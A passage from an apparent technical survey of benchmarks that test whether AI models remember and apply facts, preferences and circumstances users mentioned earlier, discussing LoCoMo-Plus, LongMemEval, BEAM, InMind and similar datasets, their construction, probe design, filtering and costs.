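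The "supportive" items contain indirect evidence for a trait. For instance, a user who complains that their newsletter section takes forever to draft may well share facts on a personal blog. The later question is whether the user has the trait.

GPT-4o-mini, reading the full history, answered 78.66% of the supportive questions correctly but only 1.58% of the opposed ones. The two figures are not directly comparable. The supportive questions are yes/no, and the dataset keeps only scenarios that support the trait, so a model that always answered "yes" would presumably do very well. On the opposed questions, a system that has missed the broken leg will almost certainly follow the trait and answer incorrectly. The opposed questions are therefore a much better test of memory, and Choi and colleagues use them as the main stress test for PGMem.

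OpenAI's o1 did better on the opposed items, but only with TaciTree, software that arranges summaries of the history in a tree and lets the model search from the general to the specific. It scored 29.70% with TaciTree and 4.95% with the raw history. Because the same model produced both scores, much of the difficulty must lie in finding the relevant circumstance among about 68,000 tokens of conversation.

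Circumstances also expire. If the user broke their leg last spring, an assistant that still steers them away from tennis is making a mistake. A designer who tests memory for circumstances has to control the time between cue and probe, or state in the history that the circumstance still applies.

### Habits learned from experience

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitMemBench*, use "implicit" in the psychologist's sense, for memory that shows up in behaviour without deliberate recall. Their 300 items fall equally into three groups:

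- **Procedures.** The model learns an unusual rule, such as a command that takes the destination before the source. It must still follow the rule after 10 to 15 misleading turns.
- **Conditioning.** The model sees the same trigger lead to a bad result several times, for example a tool that keeps failing. When the trigger returns, its first action should avoid the problem.
- **Priming.** The model reads an evocative passage, perhaps about the sea, and later does a creative task such as inventing a product name. An LLM judge compares the result with that of a control run and gives a higher score when the passage had more influence.

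DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the 17 models, at 65.3%, and GPT-5 scored 63.0%. Five doctoral students scored 100%. The models were much better at adopting a preferred option (75.0%) than at holding back from something they would normally do (17.6%). For example, they averaged only 4% on learning to avoid jargon.

The overall score is hard to interpret because it includes priming. An assistant that has just read about the sea should not necessarily give an accounting product a nautical name. Qin and colleagues found that models with stronger priming also broke more of the task's rules, with a correlation of 0.63. The separate scores for procedures and conditioning are easier to use.

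ImplicitMemBench is also a weak test of long-term storage, since each item is only about 500 tokens long and the model can see all of it. A model that fails on procedures or conditioning has failed to act on information already in its context. Memory software made little difference. Adding MemAgent to its underlying model raised the overall score by 3.9 points, while adding MEM1 lowered it by 2.1. Qin and colleagues also stored the key information in Mem0 by hand, which helped much more on some kinds of item than on others.

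### Four probes for one statement

The same cue can support several kinds of test. Suppose a user mentions in passing, "I get terribly seasick, so we always take the train on holiday."

| Probe | A passing reply | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question: "How do we usually travel on holiday?" | Says "by train" | The system did not store the remark or could not find it |
| Preference request: "How should we get from Paris to Rome?" | Recommends the train, or at least starts with it | The system does not use the remark unless the user asks about it |
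| Implicit constraint: "My sister wants us all to go dolphin-watching for her fortieth. Should I say yes?" | Brings up seasickness, or suggests watching from the shore | The search did not connect dolphins with a remark about trains, or the model did not think of the boat |
| Outside knowledge: "We'll be in Naples in June. Is Capri worth a day?" | Points out that the trip involves a ferry | Any of the above, or the model did not consider that Capri is an island |

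These interpretations depend on asking all four questions, since a failure on the dolphin probe alone does not show whether the system ever stored the remark.

The preference request needs a route for which assistants don't usually recommend the train. Many assistants would recommend the train from London to Edinburgh to anyone, so a request using that route would have a high *p*₀. They usually suggest flying from Paris to Rome, so a reply that starts with the train is better evidence of memory.

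With the Capri probe, the tester also has to rule out that the system doesn't know people reach Capri by boat. Asking "How do people get to Capri?" in a separate conversation would settle that. Often the reply to the probe is enough, since a system that says "Yes, take the ferry and see the Blue Grotto" knows about the boat but has failed to take the seasickness into account.

### What each kind of target costs

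Facts are the cheapest to verify, but a correct answer to the direct question about trains tells us little about the other three probes.

Preferences cover far more of everyday conversation, but people disagree about what follows from them. In one PersonaMem example, a user likes their yoga class because of its fixed weekly schedule and later says they have had no time to cook. The expected reply offers weekly bento-box deliveries. This is reasonable, but liking a class for its schedule doesn't show that the user wants meals on a schedule too. Three people checked 90 items for Jiang, Hao and colleagues, and judged the expected reply correct in 97.8% of cases but the best option in only 90.0%.

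People sometimes disagree with a benchmark's answer key even when they have the evidence in front of them. *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested information that appears only in the background of a user's photos and voice messages, such as pet supplies at the edge of a selfie. It also gave people the relevant evidence as text. On questions about specific facts, such as the user's pets, they chose the expected answer 93.6% of the time when the original evidence was explicit and 88.7% when it was implicit. On personalised recommendations, they chose it 86.3% and 76.8% of the time. A system that scored 80% on the implicit recommendations would therefore match the answer key more often than people did.

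Multiple-choice questions avoid some of these arguments because the designer decides which option is best. But choosing a good reply is easier than writing one. When Jiang, Yuan and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice questions alone, it scored 13.1 points lower on open-ended replies than a model trained on both formats.

Failures are clearest when they involve safety-relevant circumstances such as allergies, pregnancy and medication. Most people would agree that an assistant shouldn't recommend macarons to someone with a tree-nut allergy. But such circumstances are a small part of what users tell an assistant. A developer could do well on a benchmark that tests only these by keeping a permanent list of allergies and medicines, and the system might still forget the exam. Most of these items also require the model to withhold its usual suggestion. If the weakness that Qin and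 colleagues found carries over to longer conversations, scores will be lower on safety items than on ordinary preferences, even when the system remembers both equally well.

For a general-purpose assistant, it makes sense to include all three kinds of target and report their scores separately. An average would depend heavily on how many items of each kind the designer wrote.

### Memory, inference or social judgement?

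An implicit test measures all three. The system has to get the cue in front of the model, the model has to see why it matters now, and it has to decide that the cue is worth acting on. Leaving aside lucky passes, the chance of success is

*P*(pass) = *m* × *i* × *s*

where *m* is the probability that the cue reaches the model, *i* is the probability that the model then sees the connection, and *s* is the probability that it then responds in a way the scorer accepts. A system with *m* = 0.9, *i* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.8 passes about 50% of the time. So does one with *m* = 0.56 and both other values at 0.95. The second system needs a better search, which would do little for the first.

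The benchmarks differ in what the model has to infer. In PersonaMem-v2 and CUE-Mem, it mostly has to infer the fact from the cue, because the user never says outright what they like or own. Software that saves only explicit statements will lose this information before any probe. In the exam example and in ImplexConv's opposed items, the user states the fact plainly, and the difficulty is connecting it to a later request.

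On CUE-Mem, GPT-5.4-mini scored 72.4% on explicit evidence and 37.5% on implicit evidence when it read the whole history, with captions in place of the images and sounds. When Hu and colleagues gave it the evidence as clear text, it scored 83.4% and 78.4%. Most of the gap between explicit and implicit evidence therefore came from failing to preserve or notice the background details, although the clear text also left the model less to infer because it stated the target information directly.

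Jiang, Yuan and colleagues reach a different conclusion for PersonaMem-v2. Cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 did not significantly improve accuracy, so they argue that reasoning is the bottleneck. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the text they removed was coding and mathematics, which is easy to tell apart from talk about a person's life. The remaining 32,000 tokens still contained all the personal conversations that a model might confuse. Their training results support the argument better. A 4-billion-parameter model that they trained on similar questions scored 53.8% on multiple choice without a memory system, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat, though some of that gain may come from familiarity with the format.

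Social judgement is the hardest of the three to isolate. Suppose the seasick user has already agreed to the dolphin trip and asks only what to wear. A considerate friend might recommend a warm jacket and seasickness tablets, or only the jacket, assuming that an adult who gets seasick already knows the risk. LoCoMo-Plus's convertible example is similar, since a tactful listener might let the user talk about camping without bringing up the car they once dreamed of. Under the LoCoMo-Plus rule, the reply that leaves out the tablets and the one that leaves out the car would both count as failures of memory.

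Designers can find such items by showing people the cue and the probe together and asking them to write a reply. If half of them don't mention the cue, a system's failure to mention it is poor evidence that the system has forgotten it.

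## Choosing the conversation history and its length

The remark about seasickness tests long-term memory only if a lot of other conversation separates it from the question about dolphins. Researchers rarely have months of real private chat, so they either generate a whole history around planned events or insert the remark into an existing conversation. This choice affects how natural the history reads, how much work it takes to build, and how easily a system can spot the remark.

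### Planned and spliced histories

LoCoMo's event timelines are a simple form of planning. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) uses much more detailed plans to build BEAM, a set of 100 conversations between a simulated user and an assistant. A language model turns a topic, such as recovering from burnout, into a user profile, a circle of family and friends, and a plan of dated bullet points. GPT-4.1 adds points so that the conversation contains contradictions, changed facts and standing instructions to test. Models then write the messages in order from the plan. The longest conversations need ten linked plans. The model that writes each plan receives a summary of the earlier ones and an outline of the later ones, so a user can book tickets in one plan and travel in a later one.

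Planning makes the history coherent and records which messages contain each fact, but people still have to check the result. Two annotators gave BEAM's conversations an average of 4.53 out of 5 for coherence and 4.57 for realism. The longest conversations have about 20,000 messages, so the annotators read only 25 turns at the start, the middle and the end, plus some random turns in between. They would probably have missed a contradiction between two distant messages.

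Splicing requires much less new text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 questions for *LongMemEval* and hid the evidence for each in sessions where a simulated user asks for something else. For instance, the user might mention having bought a car while asking about insurance. Software then inserts these sessions at random among unrelated chats, some simulated and some taken from public collections. The dataset still took about 400 hours of human work, but the same questions can be used with a history of any length.

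For LoCoMo-Plus, Li and colleagues added only a two-line exchange per item to one of LoCoMo's ten conversations. This takes little work, but all the items share the same ten backgrounds. A system that handles one of those conversations badly will lose marks on many items, and the results may not apply to other kinds of users.

Spliced histories are also less coherent. Tavakoli and colleagues argue that joining different users' chats causes abrupt changes of topic, which make the relevant part easy to pick out. The surrounding chats can also make the cue no longer apply. If one of them mentions that the user has just sat their last exam, "start the new series tonight" becomes a good reply. Wu, Wang and colleagues chose simulated chats that did not conflict with the evidence, but chats taken from other users are harder to check for such conflicts. The checks that Li and colleagues describe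 for LoCoMo-Plus cover the cue and the probe, but not whether the cue is consistent with the rest of the assigned speaker's life.

A cue spliced into a conversation may also stand out from the text around it. Li and colleagues told the model that wrote the cues to include a memorable event with a distinctive detail, then a reply that closes the subject. Scores could rise if a system detects such an exchange because nothing leads up to it, or fall if the system gives it little weight because nobody mentions it again.

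Planned histories can have the opposite problem. A user preparing for an exam would naturally mention revision, nerves and evenings at home in several sessions, which gives the system more than one chance to learn about the exam. One of those mentions may also be close enough to television for a search to find it. Splicing is usually better for implicit constraints, because the designer has to control exactly what links the cue to the probe. The designer should then read the host conversation for conflicts, and show some people the history without the probe to see whether they can pick out the added lines.

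### LongMemEval

LongMemEval tests five abilities: extracting a stated fact, combining facts from several sessions, reasoning about time, using the latest version of a fact that has changed, and declining to answer when the history lacks the information. Each question in the S version comes with about 115,000 tokens of history. The M version uses the same questions with histories of 500 sessions, or about 1.5 million tokens.

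In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when it read only the relevant sessions, and 60.6% when it read the full S history. Memory systems have since come close to the maximum score. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.60%, Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* (2026) reports 94.4%, and *MemStrata* reached 95% with its local Qwen model. Small models that read the full history have improved far less. *LycheeMemory V2* reports that GPT-4.1-mini scored 66.2% with the full S history and 92.2% with the paper's memory system.

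A model can score higher with a longer history than with a shorter one if it reads only selected exchanges from the longer one. With the same note-taking prompt, GPT-4o scored 64.0% when it read the whole S history and 72.0% when it read ten exchanges from the M history, which is 13 times as long. Those ten were picked by the best search method that Wu, Wang and colleagues tried.

### BEAM

BEAM's conversations come in four lengths, from about 100,000 tokens to ten million. Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. Most of the abilities resemble LongMemEval's, but BEAM also tests whether a system follows preferences and instructions that the user gave much earlier. These questions come closer to testing implicit constraints than anything in LoCoMo.

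Ten million tokens is a long but plausible conversation history. It corresponds to about 10,400 user messages, which someone sending ten a day would write in just under three years.

The table gives overall scores in per cent. The first three rows come from Tavakoli and colleagues, who used Llama 4 Maverick and developed the LIGHT memory system. The Hindsight and Honcho scores come from *Hindsight Is #1 on BEAM* (2026) by Vectorize, which makes Hindsight.

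| | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, 2025 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 25.9 | 10.4 (latest part only) |
| Simple retrieval, 2025 | 32.3 | 33.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| LIGHT, 2025 | 35.8 | 35.9 | 33.6 | 26.6 |
| Honcho, 2026 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 40.6 |
| Mem0, 2026 | – | – | 64.1 | 48.6 |
| Hindsight, 2026 | 73.4 | 71.1 | 73.9 | 64.1 |
| SoMem with GPT-6.1 Sol, 2026 | – | – | 63.2 or 73.9 | – |

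SoMem has two scores because Fu and colleagues graded it with two LLM judges. GPT-4o-mini gave it 63.24% and GPT-6 Sol gave it 73.86%, so the choice of judge alone could account for the gap between Hindsight and Mem0 at one million tokens. The grading rule also affects scores. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) found that grading event-order questions like all the others, instead of by BEAM's own rule, raised the overall score by about four points.

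Hindsight scored 2.8 points higher at one million tokens than at 500,000, which Vectorize credits to Hindsight's architecture. But the two lengths use different conversations and questions, so the gain may only have been due to easier questions. LongMemEval is better suited to measuring the effect of length because its two versions use the same questions.

### What LongMemEval-V2 changes

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chats in the original LongMemEval with records of AI agents using websites, such as the administration pages of an online shop. Its 451 questions test whether a memory system has learned how those sites work, including what happens after a given action and which faults keep recurring. The histories are about 25 million or 115 million tokens long. They contain nothing about a user's allergies or plans, so a developer of a personal assistant still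 needs the original LongMemEval or a similar benchmark.

The procedure is more relevant to conversation tests than the content. Each memory system passes its evidence, cut to 200,000 tokens, to the same answering model, and Wu, Ji and colleagues report both accuracy and time per query. The best system, a coding agent that uses specialised instructions and helper scripts to search the records as files, scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the best ordinary retrieval system. Codex, an off-the-shelf coding agent, scored 69.3% but took about 182 seconds per query, which would be far too slow for a chat.

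One group of questions resembles a test of implicit constraints. An inexperienced colleague sends a message and a screenshot, and a good reply depends on knowing about a fault shown in earlier records. Even when Codex with GPT-5.4-mini had only the relevant records to search, it answered 51.7% of these questions correctly, compared with 98.6% of questions about what a page contains.

### When the whole history fits in the context window

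A model's context window is the most text it can read at once. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) objects that LongMemEval-S is "more of a context window test than a memory test". Its histories have about 115,000 tokens, while current models can read between 200,000 and a million. A system can therefore skip storage and search and let the model read the whole history. This approach, called the full-context baseline, will score higher as models get better at reading long texts, until the benchmark no longer separates good memory software from bad. Penfield Labs concludes that histories should be longer than the context window. *Memanto* (2026) raises the related concern that scores increasingly reflect the underlying model's reasoning instead of the memory system's design.

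The objection is strongest when the aim is to compare memory software, because a strong model can sometimes perform as well without it, as on LoCoMo. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 65.6% on LongMemEval with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the same model scored 66.6% without a memory system.

Giving the model the full history can also work much better than searching it. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested RAW-RAG, a plain search over the original messages, on MEME, a benchmark about facts that change and depend on one another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 63.17% with the full history and 43.19% with the search. On questions where one change affects other facts, it scored 48.17% with the full history and 3.66% with the search. GPT-4o-mini did worse with the full history (29.31%) than with the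 search (39.30%), so the advantage depends on using a capable model.

A history that fits in the model's context window can still be a hard test, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 26% score on LoCoMo-Plus shows. The user gets the wrong advice whether the failure is classed as one of reading or of memory.

Retrieval also beat full context on the preference questions in LongMemEval-S. In Bao and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4.1-mini got 16.7% of them right with the full history and 100% with RAW-RAG. LycheeMemory V2 reports 56.67% for the same model with full context and 83.33% with ordinary retrieval, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up. A shared topic usually makes the search easier, as with the vegetarian's meal-prep request.

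The other reply concerns cost and delay. With full context, the model must process the whole history for every message, even a simple "thank you", so memory software is worth testing on histories that a model could have read in full. The software can also be slow, though. When Bao and colleagues fed a BEAM conversation of nearly a million tokens into six systems, RAW-RAG took 20 minutes to process it and Memora took almost 27 hours. This work can happen in the background, but the assistant may need a newly mentioned fact, such as an allergy, within a few hours.

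Making histories longer is one answer to Penfield Labs's objection, but it may stop working as models accept longer inputs. Meta's Llama 4 Scout already accepts ten million tokens. A benchmark can also limit how much text a memory system may pass to the answering model, as LongMemEval-V2 does. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, for example, a system would have to select which parts of even a LoCoMo conversation to pass on.

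### How length affects implicit constraints

Li and colleagues tested the effect of length on LoCoMo and LoCoMo-Plus by varying the number of dialogue turns. They used 100 cases each of "object" memory (isolated facts about things), "episodic" memory (facts about events), and implicit constraints. As the conversation grew, scores stayed roughly stable for objects, declined steadily for events, and fell sharply for implicit constraints.

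The collapse in longer conversations helps explain the low scores on LoCoMo-Plus. Models did much better in short conversations, so they can evidently make at least some connections, such as the one between an exam and a TV series, when there is little else to attend to. But a short history also makes the task easier because a model has little to bring up except the remark about the exam.

Li and colleagues present the experiment's results as a graph and do not name the model when discussing it, so we cannot tell whether a stronger model would show the same pattern. With 100 cases, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is small compared with a collapse in scores but large enough to hide a modest decline in object memory. Scores for the three kinds also reflect more than differences in memory, because the judge can give partial credit for many factual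 answers but only a pass or a fail for implicit constraints.

Adding turns can also change both the length of the history and the distance between cue and probe. A better experiment would vary these separately by putting the seasickness remark at the start, middle and end of histories of 10,000, 100,000 and one million tokens, then asking both the direct question about trains and the indirect one about dolphins. If only the indirect score fell, the system could still find the remark but would have stopped applying it.

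### The token cost of 1,000 probes

The cost of running a benchmark depends on how many probes share a history, as well as on how long the history is. With full context, *n* probes on a history of *L* tokens take about *nL* tokens. A memory system first spends *C* tokens on building its records and then *q* tokens on each probe, which makes *C* + *nq*. It uses fewer tokens than full context once

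*n* > *C* / (*L* − *q*)

LycheeMemory V2 measured these quantities with GPT-4.1-mini. On LongMemEval-S, where *L* is about 115,000, its system used 304,700 tokens to build the records for one history and 8,880 per question. From the third question on, this is fewer tokens in total than giving the model the full history for every question. On LoCoMo, where *L* is only about 16,600, the system used 204,100 tokens per conversation and 4,010 per question, so its total is lower only from the 17th question. A-Mem used 1,459,900 and 5,560 tokens on LoCoMo, so its total is lower only from the 133rd.

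The table uses these figures to calculate the tokens needed for 1,000 probes, in millions. The row for plain retrieval assumes the settings of RAW-RAG, which retrieves 15 pieces of 256 tokens each and uses no language model to build records.

| | One 115,000-token history for all probes | A separate 115,000-token history for each probe | Ten LoCoMo conversations, 100 probes each |
|---|---|---|---|
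| Full context | 115 | 115 | 16.6 |
| Plain retrieval | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| LycheeMemory V2 | 9.2 | 313.6 | 6.1 |
| A-Mem | 16.7 | 1,279.8 | 20.2 |

The first column is closest to a deployed assistant, where one user asks many questions over time. In that setting, full context uses 30 times as many tokens as plain retrieval, and it would need a billion tokens if the history were a million tokens long. The second column follows LongMemEval-S, where each set of records serves only one question, so both memory systems use more tokens than full context does. A benchmark like this makes memory software look much less efficient than it would be in use.

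Token counts are only a rough guide to price. The full-context and plain-retrieval rows leave out the question and the reply, and no row includes the cost of computing embeddings. Providers usually charge more for text that a model writes than for text it reads, which raises the price of systems that write records. They often charge less when a model rereads the same text, which would lower the price of full context in the first column. The retrieval budget can also be varied. Kim and Koch (2026), in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, tried five budgets on 1,100 BEAM questions and found that scores rose as more text was retrieved, though each extra token helped less at the larger budgets.

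Anyone who inserts cues into existing conversations has to choose between giving each cue its own copy of the history and placing many cues in one conversation. Separate copies prevent the cues from interfering with one another, but every memory system has to process every copy. Placing 100 cues in one conversation reduces the processing to the amount in the third column, but the designer then has to make sure, for example, that a user who gets seasick in one session does not mention a sailing holiday in another.

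## Writing a later message that needs the memory without naming it

Once a cue is in the history, the designer has to write the probe, which should be a message a person might really send and whose best reply depends on the cue. For an implicit constraint, the probe also has to avoid words and topics that would let a search find the cue. These aims conflict. If a user asks which lemonade to buy, a search can easily find an earlier remark about sugary drinks. Musing about how much they have changed gives a search almost nothing to match, but the message may also be too vague for even a close friend to understand.

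### The six steps behind LoCoMo-Plus

Li and colleagues built each LoCoMo-Plus item in six steps. Language models did the writing, and people did most of the checking.

First, five commercial models, ranging from gpt-5-nano to Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the two-line cues. The instructions named one of the four types (causal, state, goal or value) and asked for a mix of topics such as work, family, health and travel.

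People then kept a cue only if it described something lasting or something that would limit later behaviour, could not easily be guessed from the surrounding lines, and would plausibly be useful for an assistant to know. For example, they would probably remove a remark about having toast that morning.

In the third step, a model wrote five candidate probes for each surviving cue. The same speaker sends the probe at least a week after the cue, and it can be a question, a statement, a feeling or a reflection. The model had to avoid the cue's nouns and verbs, create some conflict or contrast with the cue, and write something that people could connect to it but a similarity search could not. Each probe had to approach the cue from a different angle. The model also recorded a time gap, such as several months.

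Fourth, software removed pairs in which the probe resembled the cue too closely, as measured by BM25 and MPNet. Annotators then read the remaining pairs and kept those for which a helpful reply depends on the cue. Finally, Li and colleagues inserted each cue into one of LoCoMo's ten conversations and placed the probe after a gap that fits the recorded one. *Madeleine* (Shi, 2026) reports that the released code assigns the items to the ten conversations in rotation and always puts the probe on the last line, so the position of the cue determines the gap.

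The result is 401 items: 101 causal, 100 state, 100 goal and 100 value. Li and colleagues kept the set small because these items cost more to write and check than factual ones. The writing alone can be cheap, though. To train a search method, Shi had language models write about 24,000 earlier statements, each with at least three later messages, for $3.13 in total.

### What BM25 and MPNet measure

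BM25 scores a probe by the words it shares with the cue. Rare shared words raise the score more than common ones, and the formula corrects for length because a long text contains more words that could match by chance. Suppose the cue is about giving up sugary drinks and the probe is "Why did you stop drinking sugary drinks?" The match on "sugary" raises the score a lot because few turns in a conversation contain that word, while a match on "I" would add almost nothing. BM25 doesn't count synonyms as matches, so a question about soda might score zero.

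MPNet fills part of that gap. It is a language model from 2020 that can turn a text into an embedding. If **u** is the embedding of the probe and **v** that of the cue, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

A value near 1 means the model places the two texts close together, and a value near 0 means it treats them as unrelated. "Soda" and "sugary drinks" should score fairly high.

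Li and colleagues' InMind paper does not give the cut-off for either measure, so nobody could repeat the filtering exactly from it alone. The result also depends on which embedding model does the filtering. The paper explains that a stronger model has absorbed some knowledge of the world during training and may place grapefruit a little closer to the medicines it interacts with. A pair that passes the MPNet filter can therefore be easy for a newer model to link.

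### The cousin's diabetes

In one item from Li and colleagues, the speaker gave up sugary drinks because a cousin was diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. This causal cue is worth remembering because the new habit could affect many later conversations.

Months later, the speaker says, "I barely recognize the person who used to grab whatever sounded good", and adds that this person never thought about long-term consequences. The two messages share only the word "I", so BM25 can barely match them. To reply well, the system has to recall the diagnosis and recognize that it explains how the speaker's view of themselves has changed. It might reply that the cousin's illness seems to have changed more than what the speaker drinks. The reply "It's wonderful how much you've grown" would fail because the judge checks for awareness of the cue.

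This probe hides the cue by being too vague. Someone who used to grab whatever sounded good could be talking about clothes, jobs or partners. The conversation has about 600 turns, and one of them might mention the speaker's old habit of impulse buying. A reply about shopping would then be sensible but would still fail. The annotators approved the pair before Li and colleagues inserted it into a conversation, so they could not have noticed a rival explanation elsewhere in the conversation.

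A probe can also be specific and still hide the cue. Suppose the same speaker asks, "Is the refillable cup at the cinema worth the extra money?" This question shares no content words with the cue either, but anyone who knows what people put in those cups can see why the earlier remark matters. Answering "yes, if you go often" would be poor advice, whereas missing the reference in the published probe does little harm. In one of Shi's training pairs, which has a similar advantage, a user with type 2 diabetes who follows a strict low-carb diet later asks for train snacks that won't cause an afternoon crash. This pair is easier for a search to match, because diets and snacks are related topics.

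The instructions for LoCoMo-Plus allowed questions, but all four examples in the paper are statements, and in three of them the speaker is reflecting on themselves. The instructions also asked for "conflict or contrast", which may have encouraged this. Shi describes another item in which John takes salsa lessons for a cousin's wedding and a month later gets everyone dancing at an office party. A friend would enjoy making the connection, but the lessons hardly limit which replies would be appropriate. Designers testing an assistant that mostly receives requests should ask for probes in which ignoring the cue leads to worse advice.

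### Turning LoCoMo's questions into conversation

In *When Users Don't Ask*, Chang and Chen (2026) present LoCoMo-Conv, a benchmark that keeps LoCoMo's conversations but rewrites its questions as messages a user might send during a chat. They don't have to invent and insert new cues, because LoCoMo already lists the turns that contain the evidence.

The messages come in four styles: dialogue, implicit, counterfactual and composed. For the question "When did Caroline go to the support group?", a dialogue version might have Caroline say she is trying to work out when she first went. An implicit version might have her say she is nervous about going back, without asking for any fact. A counterfactual version might have her wonder how the year would have gone without the group. A composed version might combine several of these.

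Chang and Chen tested five memory systems, measuring retrieval and reply quality. Conversational wording revealed large gaps in retrieval that direct questions had not, especially for implicit and composed messages. Better retrieval did not always lead to better replies.

Shi's tests give a sense of scale. Chang and Chen's baseline uses a small embedding model, MiniLM, to pick ten turns from the conversation. Its recall, the share of the evidence that those ten turns contain, is 31.2%, and its answer score is 0.335. Shi repeated the baseline and got nearly the same results, then tried larger embedding models:

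| Search method on LoCoMo-Conv | Recall in the top ten (%) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (Chang and Chen's figures) | 31.2 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 46.2 | 0.440 |
| Shi's trained version of Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 48.1 | 0.456 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 49.6 | 0.453 |

The other three models retrieved much better than MiniLM, and this led to better answers. The differences among those three are too small to say which is best. Even the strongest search missed half the evidence, usually because it found the right topic but the wrong turn. That is a milder problem than the one in LoCoMo-Plus. Shi notes that LoCoMo-Conv's implicit messages still name the topic, so Caroline would mention the support group without asking about it. In LoCoMo-Plus, the question about a TV series never mentions the exam.

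Query rewriting, in which a language model turns the user's message into better search terms before the search, can recover some of the lost retrieval performance. Chang and Chen used a version that covers several aspects of the message. It narrowed the gap for memory that stores the original turns, but not for memory that stores condensed notes. A likely reason is that a note may have dropped the detail that the new search terms mention.

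Rewriting is less useful when the message doesn't name the topic. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat owner who asks whether lilies, many of which are poisonous to cats, would make a good centrepiece. Searching for anything about the user that makes lilies dangerous wouldn't help, because no stored remark resembles that query either. The model would have to search for "does the user keep a cat?", which means thinking of cats before it has any evidence of one. It would also have to think of small children, other pets and allergic housemates, and search for each. On LoCoMo-Plus, Shi had a model first write the kind of memory it expected to find and then search for that. The score rose from 39.7% to 41.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

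Chang and Chen also found that access to memory made replies to implicit messages fit the user's situation better, even when the replies never stated the fact in LoCoMo's answer key. They call this silent grounding. If Caroline says she is nervous about going back, a good reply may draw on what she said about the group without giving the date of her first visit. Chang and Chen therefore labelled other turns that would help with a reply, beyond LoCoMo's original evidence. Anyone who rewrites direct questions as implicit messages will need similar labels, because the original answer may not be what a good reply needs.

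### How well the probes hide their cues

In the InMind paper, Li and colleagues compared how well four benchmarks hide the relevant memory: LoCoMo, LoCoMo-Plus, LongMemEval-S and InMind. For each benchmark, they measured how similar the probe is to the relevant turn and to the rest of the history. They used BGE-small, an embedding model that had not been used to filter InMind's items. If a benchmark hides its cues well, the two sets of scores should overlap almost completely.

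In three of the four benchmarks, including LoCoMo-Plus, the relevant memory tended to be closer to the probe than the background was. InMind was the exception. This comparison comes from the InMind paper itself, so a result that favors its own benchmark warrants a little suspicion, but Shi's results point the same way. Shi measured how often a search using Qwen3-Embedding-4B placed the cue among its first ten results, before and after the model was trained to make this kind of connection.

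| Cue in the top ten (%) | LoCoMo-Plus | InMind, indirect probes | InMind, direct probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 71.1 | 5.6 | 96.8 |
| The same model after Shi's training | 83.1 | 27.7 | 93.1 |

An off-the-shelf embedding model can therefore find most of LoCoMo-Plus's cues, despite the intended "semantic disconnect." Part of the contrast with InMind comes from the amount of text searched. InMind's fact sits among about 2,600 messages, while a LoCoMo-Plus cue sits among about 600 turns. Many of those turns are friendly small talk, so few may rank above a cue written to be memorable.

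The embedding models also missed some types of cue more often than others. Qwen3-Embedding-4B missed 10.9% of the causal cues, whereas it and Google's gemini-embedding missed between 33% and 43% of the goal and value cues. A causal cue usually has to share some subject matter with its effect, but a goal such as saving for a car can affect almost any part of life, so the later message can be about something quite different.

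A designer could repeat the filtering with a newer model, but that would remove most of the items. Dropping every LoCoMo-Plus item whose cue Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranks in its top ten would leave about 116 of the 401, and only 11 of those would be causal. InMind's similarity filter discarded a similar share, 700 of 1,000 candidates.

### When people write the probes

Models wrote the probes in LoCoMo-Plus and were instructed to avoid the cue's vocabulary. To see what people would write, Shi asked four graduate students to write new probes for 200 items, 50 of each type. The students saw the cue, the time gap and the type, but not the original probe. A fifth person checked each new probe.

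BM25 found the cue in its top ten for 39% of the rewritten probes, compared with 6% of the originals. Ten turns picked at random would include one of the cue's two lines about 3% of the time, so the original probes contained very little that BM25 could use to find the cue. Embedding models also did better on the students' rewrites. Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked the cue first for 72.5% of them, compared with 41.1% of the full set of original probes.

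People seem to leave many more traces of the earlier topic than LoCoMo-Plus allows for. This makes sense because someone who has given up sugary drinks will mostly need that fact remembered when the conversation turns to drinks, meals or health. The size of the difference is less certain, because the original probes had been filtered to remove overlapping words and the students' probes had not. The students had also just read the cue, which may have led them to repeat its words, whereas a real user writing months later would not have the old message in front of them.

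Even so, 99 of the 200 rewritten probes shared no content word with the cue. Since people can evidently write messages like these without being forced to, such messages are not a purely artificial test, though a benchmark made up only of them would be odd.

*MemUse* (2026) draws on a four-month trial in which 40 people held 1,872 sessions with an assistant. Its 72 items are moments when a user's own message called for something from the past. One system answered 78.8% of direct questions about the facts involved, but referred to those facts in only 7.9% of its replies in conversation. The strangeness of machine-written probes therefore does not fully explain the gap between reciting a fact and using it.

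Logs are a poor source of the subtlest cases because researchers have to notice that a message calls for a memory before they can collect it. They can tell when a user alludes to an earlier conversation, but a user who asks about a TV series without thinking of the exam they mentioned earlier gives no sign that a memory is needed. To find such messages, researchers would have to compare each one with everything the user had said before.

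### Links that models already make

In the InMind paper, Li and colleagues raise another objection to probes written by language models. If a model generated the link between cue and probe, a tested model with similar training is likely to make the same link. A benchmark built this way contains too many of the connections that models already make and too few of those they miss. InMind avoids this by taking its links from public documents, such as official guidance on allergens.

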